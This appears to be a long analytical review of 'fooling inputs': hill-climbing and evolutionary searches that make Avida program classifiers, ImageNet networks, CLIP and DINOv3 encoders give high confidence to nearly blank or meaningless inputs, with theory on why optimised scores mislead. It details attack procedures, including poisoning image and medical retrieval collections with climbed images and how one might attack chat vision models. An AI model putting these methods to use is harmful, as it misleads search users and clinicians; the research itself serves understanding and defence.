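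However, 99 of the 780 climbs from uniform starts and 203 of the 780 from random starts led to a real replicator. A batch of 300 random strings would contain one only about once in 500,000 batches. Climbing the forest's confidence is therefore a poor way to confirm that a program replicates but a very good way to generate candidates, at least when a quick independent check is available. Climbing the smaller network's confidence also led to real replicators in 52 of 1,560 runs, so the complete absence of true positives applies to the reference network and several others, not to every classifier.

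Gupta and Adami conclude that all machine-learning methods share this vulnerability, which goes further than their experiments can support. Their tests of seven kinds of classifier show that the problem isn't peculiar to one architecture. But they trained every classifier on the same replicators and the same kind of random non-replicators, so the results don't show how much of the problem comes from the methods and how much from the training data.

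### Other search rules

In the last set of experiments, Gupta and Adami kept the reference network and compared five search rules. None of the rules found a replicator in any run, but they differed greatly in the confidence they reached within 300 queries.

| Search rule | Uniform starts | Random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy climb | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Population with truncation selection | 98.32% | 99.26% |
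| Population with tournament selection | 75.80% | 87.27% |
| Metropolis rule at a fixed temperature | 47.00% | 43.09% |
| Random walk | 28.70% | 19.30% |

These are again "best seen" figures, so a high-confidence string counts fully for a random walk even if the walk immediately leaves it. The measure also includes the starting string, which accounts for nearly half of the random walk's 28.70%.

The random walk from random starts gives a rough estimate of how common the fooling strings are. Suppose that every string has a confidence close to either 0 or 1, and that those close to 1 are scattered at random. A 19.3% chance of meeting one within 300 queries then implies that about one string in 1,400 has a confidence close to 1. The random test set had two false positives among 3,618 strings, or about one in 1,800. Neither estimate is precise, and successive strings in a walk are too similar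 to count as independent samples, but the two roughly agree. A test set of a few thousand strings will therefore contain very few high-confidence errors, though they are still common enough for a search with any guidance to find one quickly.

### Where the climbs ended

Different climbs repeatedly ended at the same strings. From uniform starts, the most common was yvwgwcwwb, which 14 of the 780 runs reached, followed by nfrwfcgbb and wwwgcxggn with 12 each. From random starts, 12 runs ended at vvwcfwvcv and 8 at wwwgcxggn. With trillions of possible strings, even one repeat would be very unlikely by chance, so the climbs clearly tend towards particular strings.

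The runs ended on more strings than Gupta and Adami suggest when they describe a small set of strings and a limited number of strong attractors. If no string occurred more than 14 times and only one occurred more than 12 times, the 780 uniform-start runs must have ended on at least 65 different strings. The same reasoning gives at least 97 for the random starts. The real numbers could be much higher. Some of the variety may come from runs that stopped early because their confidence had rounded to 1.

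Gupta and Adami also compared how often each letter occurs at each position in the final strings and in the real replicators. The two patterns are similar but don't match. The final strings mostly use a small set of letters, including those in the motifs that distinguish the two families of replicators. They take this to mean that the network has learned roughly what replicators look like but not the exact combinations of letters that let them replicate.

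The network's mistake on the strings they name is more basic than that. If nine-letter programs need the same three instructions as the eight-letter ones, which seems safe given what those instructions do, every replicator must contain v, w and x. But yvwgwcwwb and vvwcfwvcv have no x, so they cannot divide; wwwgcxggn has no v, so it cannot copy; and nfrwfcgbb has neither letter. A one-line check for the three letters would have rejected all four strings. The network also had plenty of examples to learn this rule from, since only about 2% of random strings contain all three letters and almost all the negatives in its training data therefore broke it.

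All four strings also contain letters typical of both families, such as the g and c in wwwgcxggn. We would expect this if the network mostly adds up favourable letters, so that a surplus of some can make up for the absence of others.

### How close is three letters?

Most runs ended at a Hamming distance of 3 or 4 from the nearest real replicator. Gupta and Adami see this as evidence for a "shell" of near-replicators, programs that have the right local patterns but don't work. They don't report how far an ordinary string is from the nearest replicator, so we can't tell whether 3 or 4 is close.

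An upper limit is easy to calculate. The number of strings within distance n of one replicator, including the replicator itself, is

B(n) = sum over k from 0 to n of C(9, k) × 25^k

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k positions differ, and 25^k is the number of ways to fill them with different letters. Multiplying B(n) by 36,171 and dividing by 26^9 gives the largest possible share of all strings that lie within distance n of some replicator.

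| Distance n | Strings within n of one replicator | Share of all strings, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 226 | 0.00015% |
| 2 | 22,726 | 0.015% |
| 3 | 1,335,226 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 50,553,976 | 34% |

A distance of 3 is therefore close. If the 1,560 final strings were random, at most about 14 would be expected to lie within distance 3 of a replicator. A distance of 4 is much less informative, because up to a third of all strings may be that near. The true share is lower than a third because the replicators cluster, so the regions around them overlap and the calculation counts the strings in the overlaps several times. Someone with the full list of replicators could estimate the true share by measuring the distance from a few thousand random strings to their nearest replicators.

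Even the closer strings have three wrong letters out of nine, a third of the program, so they are near-misses only in a limited sense. Gupta and Adami expect the gap to grow in larger spaces, where they also think false peaks will far outnumber true ones. The two-letter example in the previous section shows that this need not hold for every classifier, but the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues produced are further from real photographs than these strings are from real replicators.

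### What follows for detecting life elsewhere

Gupta and Adami's motivation was the search for extraterrestrial life. Several research groups have trained classifiers to tell samples of biological origin from others with nearly 98% accuracy. The data come from an instrument that heats a sample, separates the fragments and measures their masses, and a space probe could carry one. Such a classifier can learn only from samples from Earth, meteorites and laboratories, but a sample from Mars or Europa could be unlike any of them.

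Gupta and Adami warn in their abstract that using AI to detect life "is likely to yield significant false positives". They are more cautious in the discussion, where they acknowledge that the study "can only suggest a vulnerability" because real detectors analyse chemical signatures, not molecular sequences. The analogy also rests on the assumption that life everywhere stores information in unbranched chains of different building blocks, and they accept that weakening this assumption would weaken their conclusions.

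The cautious version is better supported. One of the classifiers for real samples uses 8,149 features of the instrument's output, and a search that could change each feature freely would soon produce readings that no physical sample could give. A fooling input found this way would be little evidence about the samples a probe might collect. Samples on Mars also haven't been optimized to raise a classifier's confidence. The important measure for a mission is how often lifeless material gets a high confidence without any search.

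In Smith's report, Adami answers that the number of sequences that could fool the network is vast, "so the likelihood of encountering such a sequence is substantial". The number alone doesn't establish this, because the billions of strings that fool the network in Avida make up less than a tenth of a percent of the total on the estimates above. The concern is serious because life may be much rarer still, in which case most of the positive results would be false even at a low error rate. Alien samples might also fool a classifier far more often than random strings fooled this one, because they could differ systematically from everything in the classifier's training data. The Avida experiment doesn't measure that, since its test strings came from the same source as its training strings.

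Caleb Scharf of NASA's Ames Research Center told Cooper that the study "points astutely to a critical challenge in life detection". He thinks part of the solution may be to let a classifier label a sample "unknown", whereas the Avida network had to choose between life and non-life. Scharf has an interest in the outcome because, according to Carnegie Science's *Teaching A.I. to Detect Life*, he and Michael Wong lead a five-year, $5 million NASA-funded project to develop AI tools for detecting life. Scharf (2025) had already argued in *The Opportunities From Machine Learning Applications in Astrobiology* that the field should evaluate machine learning systematically or risk getting less science out of its data.

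Adami doesn't want astrobiologists to give up on AI either. In Smith's report, he recommends checking its work independently, with a human in the loop. This is easier for samples that will return to Earth than for a rover that has to decide on the spot which rock to examine more closely. But a false positive may only waste some of the rover's time, provided that nobody announces the classifier's output as a discovery.

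Gupta told Smith in July 2026 that the team planned to retrain the model on real-world data and see how easy it is to deceive, but no results seem to have appeared yet. The closest recent work concerns radio signals. Cowing (2026), in *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector*, reports on a test of a neural network that looks for signs of alien technology in data from the Breakthrough Listen project. Such detectors narrow down the candidates before a human looks at them, which is close to the division of labour that Adami recommends.

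## Fooling images: from evolved patterns to single pixels on a black canvas

Unlike with Avida programs, checking whether a picture has the target property requires human judgement, but experimenters can run the search against networks that people have used in practice. Nguyen and colleagues were the first to do this. They wanted to evolve pictures that a network would label with high confidence and hoped that people would recognise them too, so they did not set out to fool the network.

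### Evolved patterns

The experiments used two networks, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet classifies the handwritten digits of MNIST and gets fewer than 1% of them wrong. AlexNet classifies photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs, and its top prediction is wrong for 43% of new photographs.

Their search, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive of the best image found so far for each class. At each step it mutates a random image from the archive and runs the network on the result. If the new image scores higher than the current best in any class, it replaces that image. For a single class this is the same greedy rule, since the best score can only rise, but the new image can come from another class's entry. A mutated lizard picture may turn out to be the best toy dog so far, so a class can improve even when mutating its own best image no longer helps. Each query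 also tests the image against all 1,000 classes at once.

Nguyen and colleagues represented images in two ways. The direct encoding is a list of numbers, one per pixel for MNIST and three per pixel for ImageNet. The search starts from random noise, and each mutation changes each number with a probability that starts at 10% and halves every 1,000 generations. An ImageNet picture has 196,608 numbers, so on average an early mutation changes nearly 20,000 of them, and a mutation after 15,000 generations changes fewer than one.

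The other encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a pixel's position (x, y) and returns its colour. Running it at every position produces a complete picture. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that one CPPN draws only one picture, unlike today's image generators. A CPPN's units apply functions such as the sine or the bell-shaped Gaussian. Passing y through a sine repeats a pattern from top to bottom, and passing x through a Gaussian makes the left and right halves mirror each other. A single mutation can therefore change the whole picture in a regular way.

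CPPNs can produce recognisable pictures. Users of the website PicBreeder, who choose which pictures will have offspring, had already evolved some, and the ImageNet network's top label often matched the name the breeder had given. So if evolution against AlexNet produced unrecognisable pictures, the encoding could not be the only cause.

On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like handwritten digits. On ImageNet, the direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99%. CPPNs reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, slightly above AlexNet's median of 86.7% on the real photographs it classified correctly.

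The CPPN pictures usually contain something typical of their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the "remote control" has a grid of buttons, and the "starfish" has the orange of the animal and the blue of the water. Many repeat one element more often than the real object would. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand, the confidence fell slightly in many images, so the extra copies had added to it. They conclude that the networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object. They give examples rather than a count, but these fit the replicator strings in Avida, where extra favourable letters seemed to make up for missing ones.

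Many images also fooled networks that were not used to evolve them. When two copies of the ImageNet network differed only in their random starting weights, about 64% of the images evolved on one copy got the same top label from the other. Both copies gave that label with at least 99% confidence for only 6% of the images. About one image in five kept its label between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture. Chance agreement would be far lower with 1,000 classes, so the patterns must contain features that separately trained networks both learn.

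### What people see in the patterns

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* tested whether the patterns are as meaningless to people as "unrecognisable" suggests. In its first experiment, 200 people saw 48 evolved patterns, each with AlexNet's label and one taken at random from the other 47, and guessed which AlexNet had chosen. People could anticipate AlexNet's choice. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the interpretation. It found that agreement between people and AlexNet was weak and varied widely across people and images, and it attributes the agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. With better controls, agreement dropped to near chance.

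The two papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because a person can pick "baseball" over "bagel" for a white picture with red stitches without seeing a baseball in it. Nguyen and colleagues remark that the label often makes sense once the viewer has been told what it is. Some of their evolved pictures, such as a chain-link fence and a strawberry, do resemble the real thing. The median confidence of 88.11% that evolution reached includes pictures like these, so not all of the pictures behind it are clear cases of fooling.

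### A few pixels on a plain canvas

Earlier fooling images still contained patterns, such as an armadillo's armour, and a network might simply have been responding to those. In *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) tried to remove this ambiguity with "sparse fooling images", which are single-colour canvases with a few altered pixels, too few to form a pattern.

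For a linear classifier with two classes, they worked out exactly when such an image exists. On a black canvas all pixel values are 0, and so is the logit (they leave out the constant term). Raising pixel i to the full brightness of 255 adds 255 × w_i to the logit, where w_i is the difference between the two classes' weights for that pixel. With k altered pixels, a black canvas can reach a confidence of M exactly when

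ln(M / (1 − M)) ≤ 255 × (sum of the k largest positive w_i)

The left side is 2.2 for a confidence of 0.9 and 9.2 for 0.9999. So a confidence of 0.9999 takes only about four times as much total weight as 0.9, and a few more pixels can often supply the difference.

The search on deep networks uses differential evolution, which needs only the network's confidences. It keeps 500 candidates, each a list of pixel positions and colours. It makes each new candidate by adding half the difference between two existing candidates to a third, and the new candidate replaces an old one only if it gets a higher confidence. With 3,000 rounds, one image takes 1.5 million queries.

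They tested this on CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes. Changing five pixels on a black canvas was enough to raise the network VGG16's average confidence to 99% in each class. Before the search began, the network had already wrongly scored the plain black canvas 62% for "cat" and 35% for "frog", but it had scored it 0% for the other eight classes.

The colour of the canvas made a large difference. From a blue canvas, the search never raised VGG16's confidence in "car" above 0%, even with 125 altered pixels. This was probably a weakness of the search, as Kumano and colleagues also suspected. A second method, with full access to the network, did find sparse blue images that VGG16 labelled "car". The results from a green canvas also suggest a weak search. Average confidence in "bird" was 74% with 5 altered pixels but only 31% with 25, although a search that may alter 25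 pixels can leave 20 of them green and do at least as well.

They trace the problem to max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of the image and discards its position. On MNIST, a network with max pooling gave nearly every five-pixel image a confidence of about 100%, whether the canvas was black, grey or white. Without max pooling, the same network was fooled almost only on a black canvas. A third design, CapsNet, never exceeded 21% confidence, but this is not much of a defence because it averaged only 20% on real digits. Max pooling cannot be the whole explanation, since the network that later proved easiest to fool, ViT-B/16, has no max-pooling layers.

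Fooling the classifier was again harder on ImageNet, where almost all of the five-pixel images failed against ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015. Kumano and colleagues did find one grey canvas with ten altered pixels that ResNet-50 labelled "centipede" with 91% confidence, so Gupta and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that the method failed to produce successful fooling images on ImageNet. That search took about 30 million queries, compared with 250,000 for each of the failures. Five pixels are also only 0.01% of an ImageNet picture, compared with 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 picture, so the failures don't show that sparse images cannot work at this size.

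### One pixel at a time

In December 2025, Gupta and colleagues applied the greedy climb to ImageNet, calling their method SPOOF (Simple Pixel Operations for Out-of-Distribution Fooling). It starts from a black canvas of 224 × 224 pixels. Each query sets one colour channel (red, green or blue) of a random pixel to a random value between 0 and 1, and the acceptance rule is the same as for the nine-letter programs. The method can change any number of pixels, and each of the 1,000 classes gets its own canvas and 50,000 queries.

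They ran SPOOF against AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. They also re-implemented both of Nguyen and colleagues' searches and gave them the same number of queries per class.

| Network | Search | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Classes fooled | Pixels changed | Runtime (hours) |
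|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN | 99.15% | 91.43% | 98.72% | 100% | 73.80 |
| AlexNet | Direct | 99.91% | 93.76% | 99.14% | 100% | 1.92 |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 96.85% | 75.42% | 89.12% | 2.35% | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN | 81.82% | 72.77% | 97.12% | 100% | 75.28 |
| ResNet-50 | Direct | 79.51% | 71.52% | 96.44% | 100% | 3.06 |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 98.02% | 79.53% | 96.04% | 1.25% | 0.58 |
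| ViT-B/16 | CPPN | 92.41% | 87.23% | 99.68% | 100% | 77.80 |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct | 99.49% | 99.13% | 100% | 100% | 6.39 |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 99.61% | 99.41% | 100% | 3.62% | 1.65 |

SPOOF has the highest median on ResNet-50 and, narrowly, on ViT-B/16, but the lowest on AlexNet. Unlike the other searches, it produces nearly black images and runs quickly. On Nvidia's H200 processors, it takes 1.65 hours to cover 1,000 classes on ViT-B/16, or about six seconds per image. Every search in the table made the same number of queries, so SPOOF is faster because it does less work around each query. It doesn't have to manage populations or draw patterns.

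Regular patterns made the search for fooling images faster, but they were not necessary to fool an ImageNet network. The 2015 results had suggested that they were, with a median confidence of 21.59% for noise and 88.11% for CPPN patterns. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the low figure for noise with the original settings, at 8,000 queries per class. When they used 50,000 queries and a larger population, the median for noise on AlexNet rose from 25.89% to 99.91%, slightly above that for CPPN patterns.

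The "classes fooled" column is less impressive than it looks, because a class can count as fooled without high confidence. In the original-settings run with noise, 65% of AlexNet's classes counted as fooled even though half of the images scored below 26% confidence. Presumably a class counts if the network ranks it first.

SPOOF likewise did much worse on many classes than its medians suggest. AlexNet's median was 96.85% but its mean was only 75.42%, so the lower half of its classes must have averaged between 51% and 54%. The same calculation gives 59% to 61% for ResNet-50. ViT-B/16 was the only model whose lower half did about as well as the rest, averaging around 99%.

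However, each climb made only 50,000 random proposals, and an image has 150,528 channel values, so about 72% of them were never tried. A longer run would probably have raised the classifier's confidence in many of the resistant classes.

Black was the best starting canvas, white was a little slower, and random noise was the worst. Starting from noise, ResNet-50 was very hard to fool, while ViT-B/16 was still easy to fool. The query budget helps explain why noise is difficult. A climb that tries only 28% of the values leaves at least 72% of the noise in place, and that noise interferes with any signal the climb builds.

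SPOOF also fooled LeNet on MNIST with 99.68% confidence, but it changed 21% of the canvas, or about 165 of 784 pixels, so only the larger fooling images are nearly blank.

### Classes that resist

Nguyen and colleagues found that CPPNs did especially poorly on the dog and cat classes. Kumano and colleagues found the same with five-pixel images on ResNet-50. ImageNet distinguishes many breeds of dog, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons why this might make the network harder to fool. The network has seen more dogs and cats than other kinds of object, so it may have learned them better. Or high confidence in a single breed may be hard to reach, because a feature that raises the logit for "golden retriever" also raises the logits for other dogs.

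The softmax formula shows how strong this competition could be. The resistant band has 130 classes, so if a picture raised all their logits equally, none could get more than 1/130 of the confidence, or about 0.8%. To give one breed 90%, the search would have to raise its logit about 7 above each of the other 129. Against a single rival, a lead of 2.2 would be enough.

More dog pictures and more rival breeds may slow the search on some networks, but they don't reliably prevent fooling. ViT-B/16 learned the same ImageNet classes, including the dogs and cats, and SPOOF fooled it in all 1,000. One could compare logits to tell the two explanations apart on the older networks. If competition between breeds is the cause, the dog logits should climb as high as those for other classes while the dog confidences stay low.

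### Current vision models

The three networks in the SPOOF experiments date from 2012, 2015 and 2020. Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 "arguably the current state-of-the-art classifier", but it was already five years old. The comparison includes only one transformer, so we can't tell whether its weakness comes from its design or from how its developers trained it.

Many newer vision systems use encoders instead of classifiers with a fixed list of labels. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. An image search engine can compare this embedding with a caption's by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. In October 2026, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues ran almost the same pixel climb against encoders, using this similarity as the score (*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*). They tested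 CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv3, a 2025 encoder that learned from images alone. The climbs started from a white canvas and again had 50,000 queries.

| Encoder and target | Mean similarity, white canvas | Mean similarity, real photographs | Mean similarity, climbed images | Intended target ranked first among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet class names | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 94.1% |
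| CLIP, Flickr30k captions | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 87.6% |
| DINOv3, average image of an ImageNet class | −0.04 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 85.8% |

The climbs altered fewer than 1% of the channel values on average. The same number of random alterations brought the intended target to first place only 0.1% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance, so the result depends on which dots are chosen. These scores are similarities, not confidences, and a score of 0.33 does not mean near-certainty. But a search engine only ranks images, and a nearly blank canvas ranked above the average real photograph.

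Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, had already found single unrecognisable images that outscored real ones for many captions at once. One image from their black-box search, aimed at 25 ImageNet classes, scored higher than 98% of the real photographs in those classes. They attribute this to CLIP never aligning captions and photographs well. Even a good match scores only about 0.3, which leaves room for an artificial image to score higher. The new results partly support this, since climbs against CLIP ranked the intended target first far less often when the target was an image (28% on ImageNet) than when it was a caption (94%). But DINOv3 has no captions and was still easy to fool, so the gap between text and images is not the only cause.

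The best canvas differed from SPOOF's. With CLIP and ImageNet class names, the success rate fell from 94.1% on white to 35.3% on black and 0.1% on random noise. Gupta and colleagues had concluded from their classifiers that fooling images are abundant even in pure noise. That may be true of ViT-B/16, but hill-climbing with this budget did not find them in noise with these encoders.

The climbed images are also fragile. Saving them as JPEG files cut the success rate from 94% to 14% for CLIP and from 83% to 0% for DINOv3, in a sample of 64 targets for each model. When images made for one version of CLIP were tested on another, it ranked the intended target first only about 1% of the time. By contrast, about one in five CPPN patterns kept its label on a network of another design. Evolved patterns seem to exploit features that many networks share, while scattered dots seem to exploit peculiarities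 of a single model. If so, the two kinds of image are evidence of different flaws, but nobody has compared them on the same current model.

Larger models may be harder to fool. Among three versions of DINOv3, the success rate fell from 96.5% for the smallest to 85.8% and then 72.5% for the largest. Because the search had a fixed budget, the larger model may have fewer fooling images, or they may just take longer to find.

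Someone who can add files to an image collection could exploit fooling images without changing the model. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues mixed 1,000 hill-climbed images, one per class, into 1.28 million real photographs. For 32% of the class names, a search for the name returned the nearly blank hill-climbed image first. With BiomedCLIP, an encoder for medical images, a hill-climbed image matched the radiologist's report better than the patient's own chest X-ray did in 91% of 500 cases. In a second collection, which used published figure captions instead of reports, the hill-climbed image was the better match in 55% of cases.

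Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, started from real photographs and used gradients to distort them until the objects turned into coloured noise, while the network kept its original label with about 100% confidence. A second network, which stood in for a human observer, recognised only 49% of the most distorted CIFAR-10 pictures. Transfer again fell as the task became harder, from about 97% on MNIST to 36% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet photographs. However, the ImageNet networks he tested, ResNet-152 and VGG-16, are about as old as ResNet-50.

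Much less is known about vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B one of the "X-rays" they had made by hill-climbing and asked whether it was a lung X-ray. Its answer described a black image with no diagnostic content. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, the question itself suggested that the image might not be an X-ray, and the image had been made to fool a different model.

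Other tests suggest that such models often fail to detect missing evidence. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes what Tong and colleagues call a "mirage", in which a model confidently answers a question about an image that nobody has supplied. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave seven open models the option of answering "unknown". With no picture, six never chose it and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. Two models chose it for about 80% of very noisy pictures, but no model chose it for more than 9% of heavily blackened ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model never chose it under any of these conditions, so its correct answer about the blank X-ray may have depended on being asked directly.

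In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled four leading commercial models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2, with adversarial examples, which were real images subtly altered using public CLIP models. Nobody seems to have published a climb from a blank canvas against such a model. It would be harder to run than the climb against AlexNet, because the search needs a confidence score after every change and a chat model normally returns text. The finished image would also have to survive any resizing or compression along the way, which the climbed images for CLIP and DINOv3 mostly did not.

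## Why an accurate classifier is confidently wrong on so many inputs

In Avida, the problem arises largely because non-replicators far outnumber replicators. At the error rate that Gupta and Adami measured on random non-replicators, their network would accept about 3 billion of them, or roughly 80,000 for every replicator. This estimate is based on only two errors, and its 95% range runs from about 10,000 to 300,000 per replicator. Even at the lower end, a string picked at random from those the network accepts is almost certainly a non-replicator.

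The random walks, which involve no selection, suggest a similar error rate. An exact count is also feasible. One modern graphics processor could perhaps run a network with 280,000 weights on every nine-letter string in a day, which would take about 3 × 10^18 arithmetic operations.

The false-positive rate would have to be about one in 150 million for real replicators to make up even half of the accepted strings. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would require testing about 450 million random non-replicators and classifying all of them correctly. The test set had 3,618. An accuracy of 99.97% is therefore compatible with almost any outcome of the climb, including the one that occurred. If each of the 1,560 climbs had ended on a random accepted string, the expected number of real replicators among them would have been 0.02.

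### Combinations multiply the false positives

The two-letter example had as many false top-scoring strings as real ones. Now suppose a string has m pairs of letters and has the target property only if every pair is ab or ba. The classifier again adds 4 to the logit for each a or b and subtracts 4 for any other letter. It starts from 4 − 8m, so only strings containing only a's and b's get a positive logit. There are 4^m such strings, all with a confidence of 0.982, and 2^m of them are real. A climb from a string of c's is equally likely to end on any of the 4^m strings, so its chance of ending on a real one is 1 in 2^m.

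| Pairs | Top-scoring strings | Real ones | Chance that a climb ends on a real one | Random negatives per false positive | Average queries per climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 2 | 337 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 1 in 4 | 38,000 | 104 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 1 in 8 | 5.5 million | 184 |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 1 in 16 | 870 million | 272 |

With four pairs, 15 of every 16 climbs end on a false string, but a test set of 10,000 random negatives has about a 1 in 87,000 chance of containing one, so a tester would measure 100% accuracy. Each further pair halves the climb's chance of success and makes the errors more than a hundred times harder to find by random testing.

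The climb is still useful to someone who can check whether the final string is a real four-pair string. Finding one takes 16 climbs on average, or about 4,350 queries, whereas drawing strings at random would take 13 billion attempts.

A neural network isn't limited to adding up letters, so it could in principle learn that aa is wrong, but nothing in an ordinary training set would teach it that. With 29,000 random negatives, the chance that even one consists entirely of a's and b's is about 1 in 30,000. Many of the negatives contain aa, but they also contain other letters, and the additive rule already rejects them because of those letters.

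Training therefore has to settle on one of many functions that all fit the data. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied which one it tends to be, using inputs that are each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a sum of products of them, and its degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in one term. An additive function has degree 1. One of their examples is a majority vote among three voters:

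majority = (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1·x2·x3) / 2

Suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. Then another function fits the data equally well:

(x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − x1·x3 − x2·x3) / 2

This function has degree 2 instead of 3, and the theory predicts that training will lead to it. If voters 1 and 2 vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, the true majority is −1, but the learned function gives +1. The training data did not include this combination, and the function is correct on every vote it did include.

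Abbe and colleagues proved this preference for low degree in three simple kinds of network and found it experimentally in some transformers, but it isn't universal. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) reports that when each input could take five values instead of two, a transformer learned a function of degree 4 even though a linear one would have fitted the data. It is therefore unclear how far the theory applies to strings over 26 letters. Still, the replicator network's errors look like those of a mostly additive score. The network accepted strings without essential instructions if they had enough other favourable letters, and logistic regression, which is purely additive, did equally well on the test set.

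### Why the climb rarely gets stuck

An additive score has no local optima except its best strings. In any other string, at least one position holds a letter that isn't the best for that position, and replacing it with the best one raises the score, whatever the other letters are. The climb can therefore continue from any start until it reaches a best string.

A climb doesn't have to reach the highest-scoring string to fool the classifier. For an additive score with one best letter at each of nine positions, reaching the best string takes about 640 queries on average, and only about 6% of climbs would get there within 300. But a logit of 10 is enough for a confidence that prints as 1.0000, so if the best string scores well above that, many lower-scoring strings will also print as 1.0000. This may be part of why the Avida climbs ended on so many different strings.

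At the other extreme, if every string had an independent random score, one string in 226 would be a local optimum, because it would only have to score higher than its 225 neighbours. A climb would typically stop after five or six accepted changes. Adami's figure for the real network was about 15, which suggests that its confidence surface is much closer to the additive case. Nguyen and colleagues had thought local optima might prevent their search from reaching high confidence, but it reached high confidence on most ImageNet classes when it produced regular patterns.

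Trained networks are not exactly additive, and climbs sometimes stall. The larger Avida network seems to have had two starting strings from which no single change raised its confidence, and tree-based classifiers have plateaus. Restarting elsewhere or accepting changes that leave the score equal often solves this, so a stalled climb is weak evidence that a classifier has no fooling inputs.

### Maximising a score also maximises its errors

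An input can get a high confidence score because it has the target property or because the classifier overestimates the probability that it does, so searching for the highest score partly selects for overestimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. In its example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst estimates each with a random error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With 300 options, it would average about 2.9. For the same reason, good calibration on a test set doesn't carry over to the inputs that a search selects.

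How much harm this does depends on the errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) analyses the simplest case, where the score is the true value plus independent noise, and the value and noise are both normally distributed. The true value then rises with the score, but more slowly. If the value and noise have equal variance, half of every gain in the score is a gain in true value, so searching for higher scores is still worthwhile.

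If large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows, the outcome can be much worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that optimizing such a score too far can make it negatively correlated with the goal. Even when the overall correlation between score and goal is 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive. A climb that ends on one string out of trillions is far more selective than that.

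*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes "regressional" cases, where the score is a noisy measure of the goal, from "extremal" ones, where optimisation goes beyond the range in which the score and the goal were related. Ozbulak and colleagues' altered photographs of an arctic fox are clearly extremal, since they produced far higher logits than any genuine photograph did.

The Avida result is harder to interpret. Confidence is informative up to a point, because replicators are about 1,800 times as common among the strings the network accepts as among all strings. It is unknown whether they become more or less common as confidence rises further, and the 1,560 failures can't settle this because the expected number of successes was so small. Starting climbs on the logit from real replicators could help answer the question. If these climbs ended on non-replicators with higher logits, the search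 would be moving past replicators rather than just failing to find them.

### Discriminative and generative models

Nguyen and colleagues thought their fooling images most likely arose because the networks were discriminative models. A discriminative model learns p(y | x), the probability of each label y given an input x. It only has to find a boundary between the classes, and it assigns everything on one side of that boundary to a class, including inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. A generative model learns p(x, y), from which one can compute both p(y | x) and p(x), the probability of the input itself. A fooling image might then be recognizable by its very low p(x).

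The label probability alone is not enough, even if it comes from a generative model. Suppose a picture of static has a probability of 10^−30 under the model's description of dogs and 10^−40 under its description of cats. If the two classes are equally common, the confidence in "dog" is

10^−30 / (10^−30 + 10^−40) = 0.9999999999

The picture is extremely unlikely as a dog, but it is even less likely as a cat, and the division that produces the confidence score removes the information that it is neither.

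The regions that discriminative networks assign to a class can be enormous. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise images and used gradients to raise the confidence in a chosen class above 0.9. They then used the participation ratio to measure how many directions the finished images varied in. This ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and equals the number of pixel values if the variation is spread evenly over all of them. On CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 pixel values, the images that an ordinary network assigned to a class varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were over 130,000 and roughly 20. For CLIP, the region for a caption of random letters was about as large as the region for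 "a photo of a bedroom".

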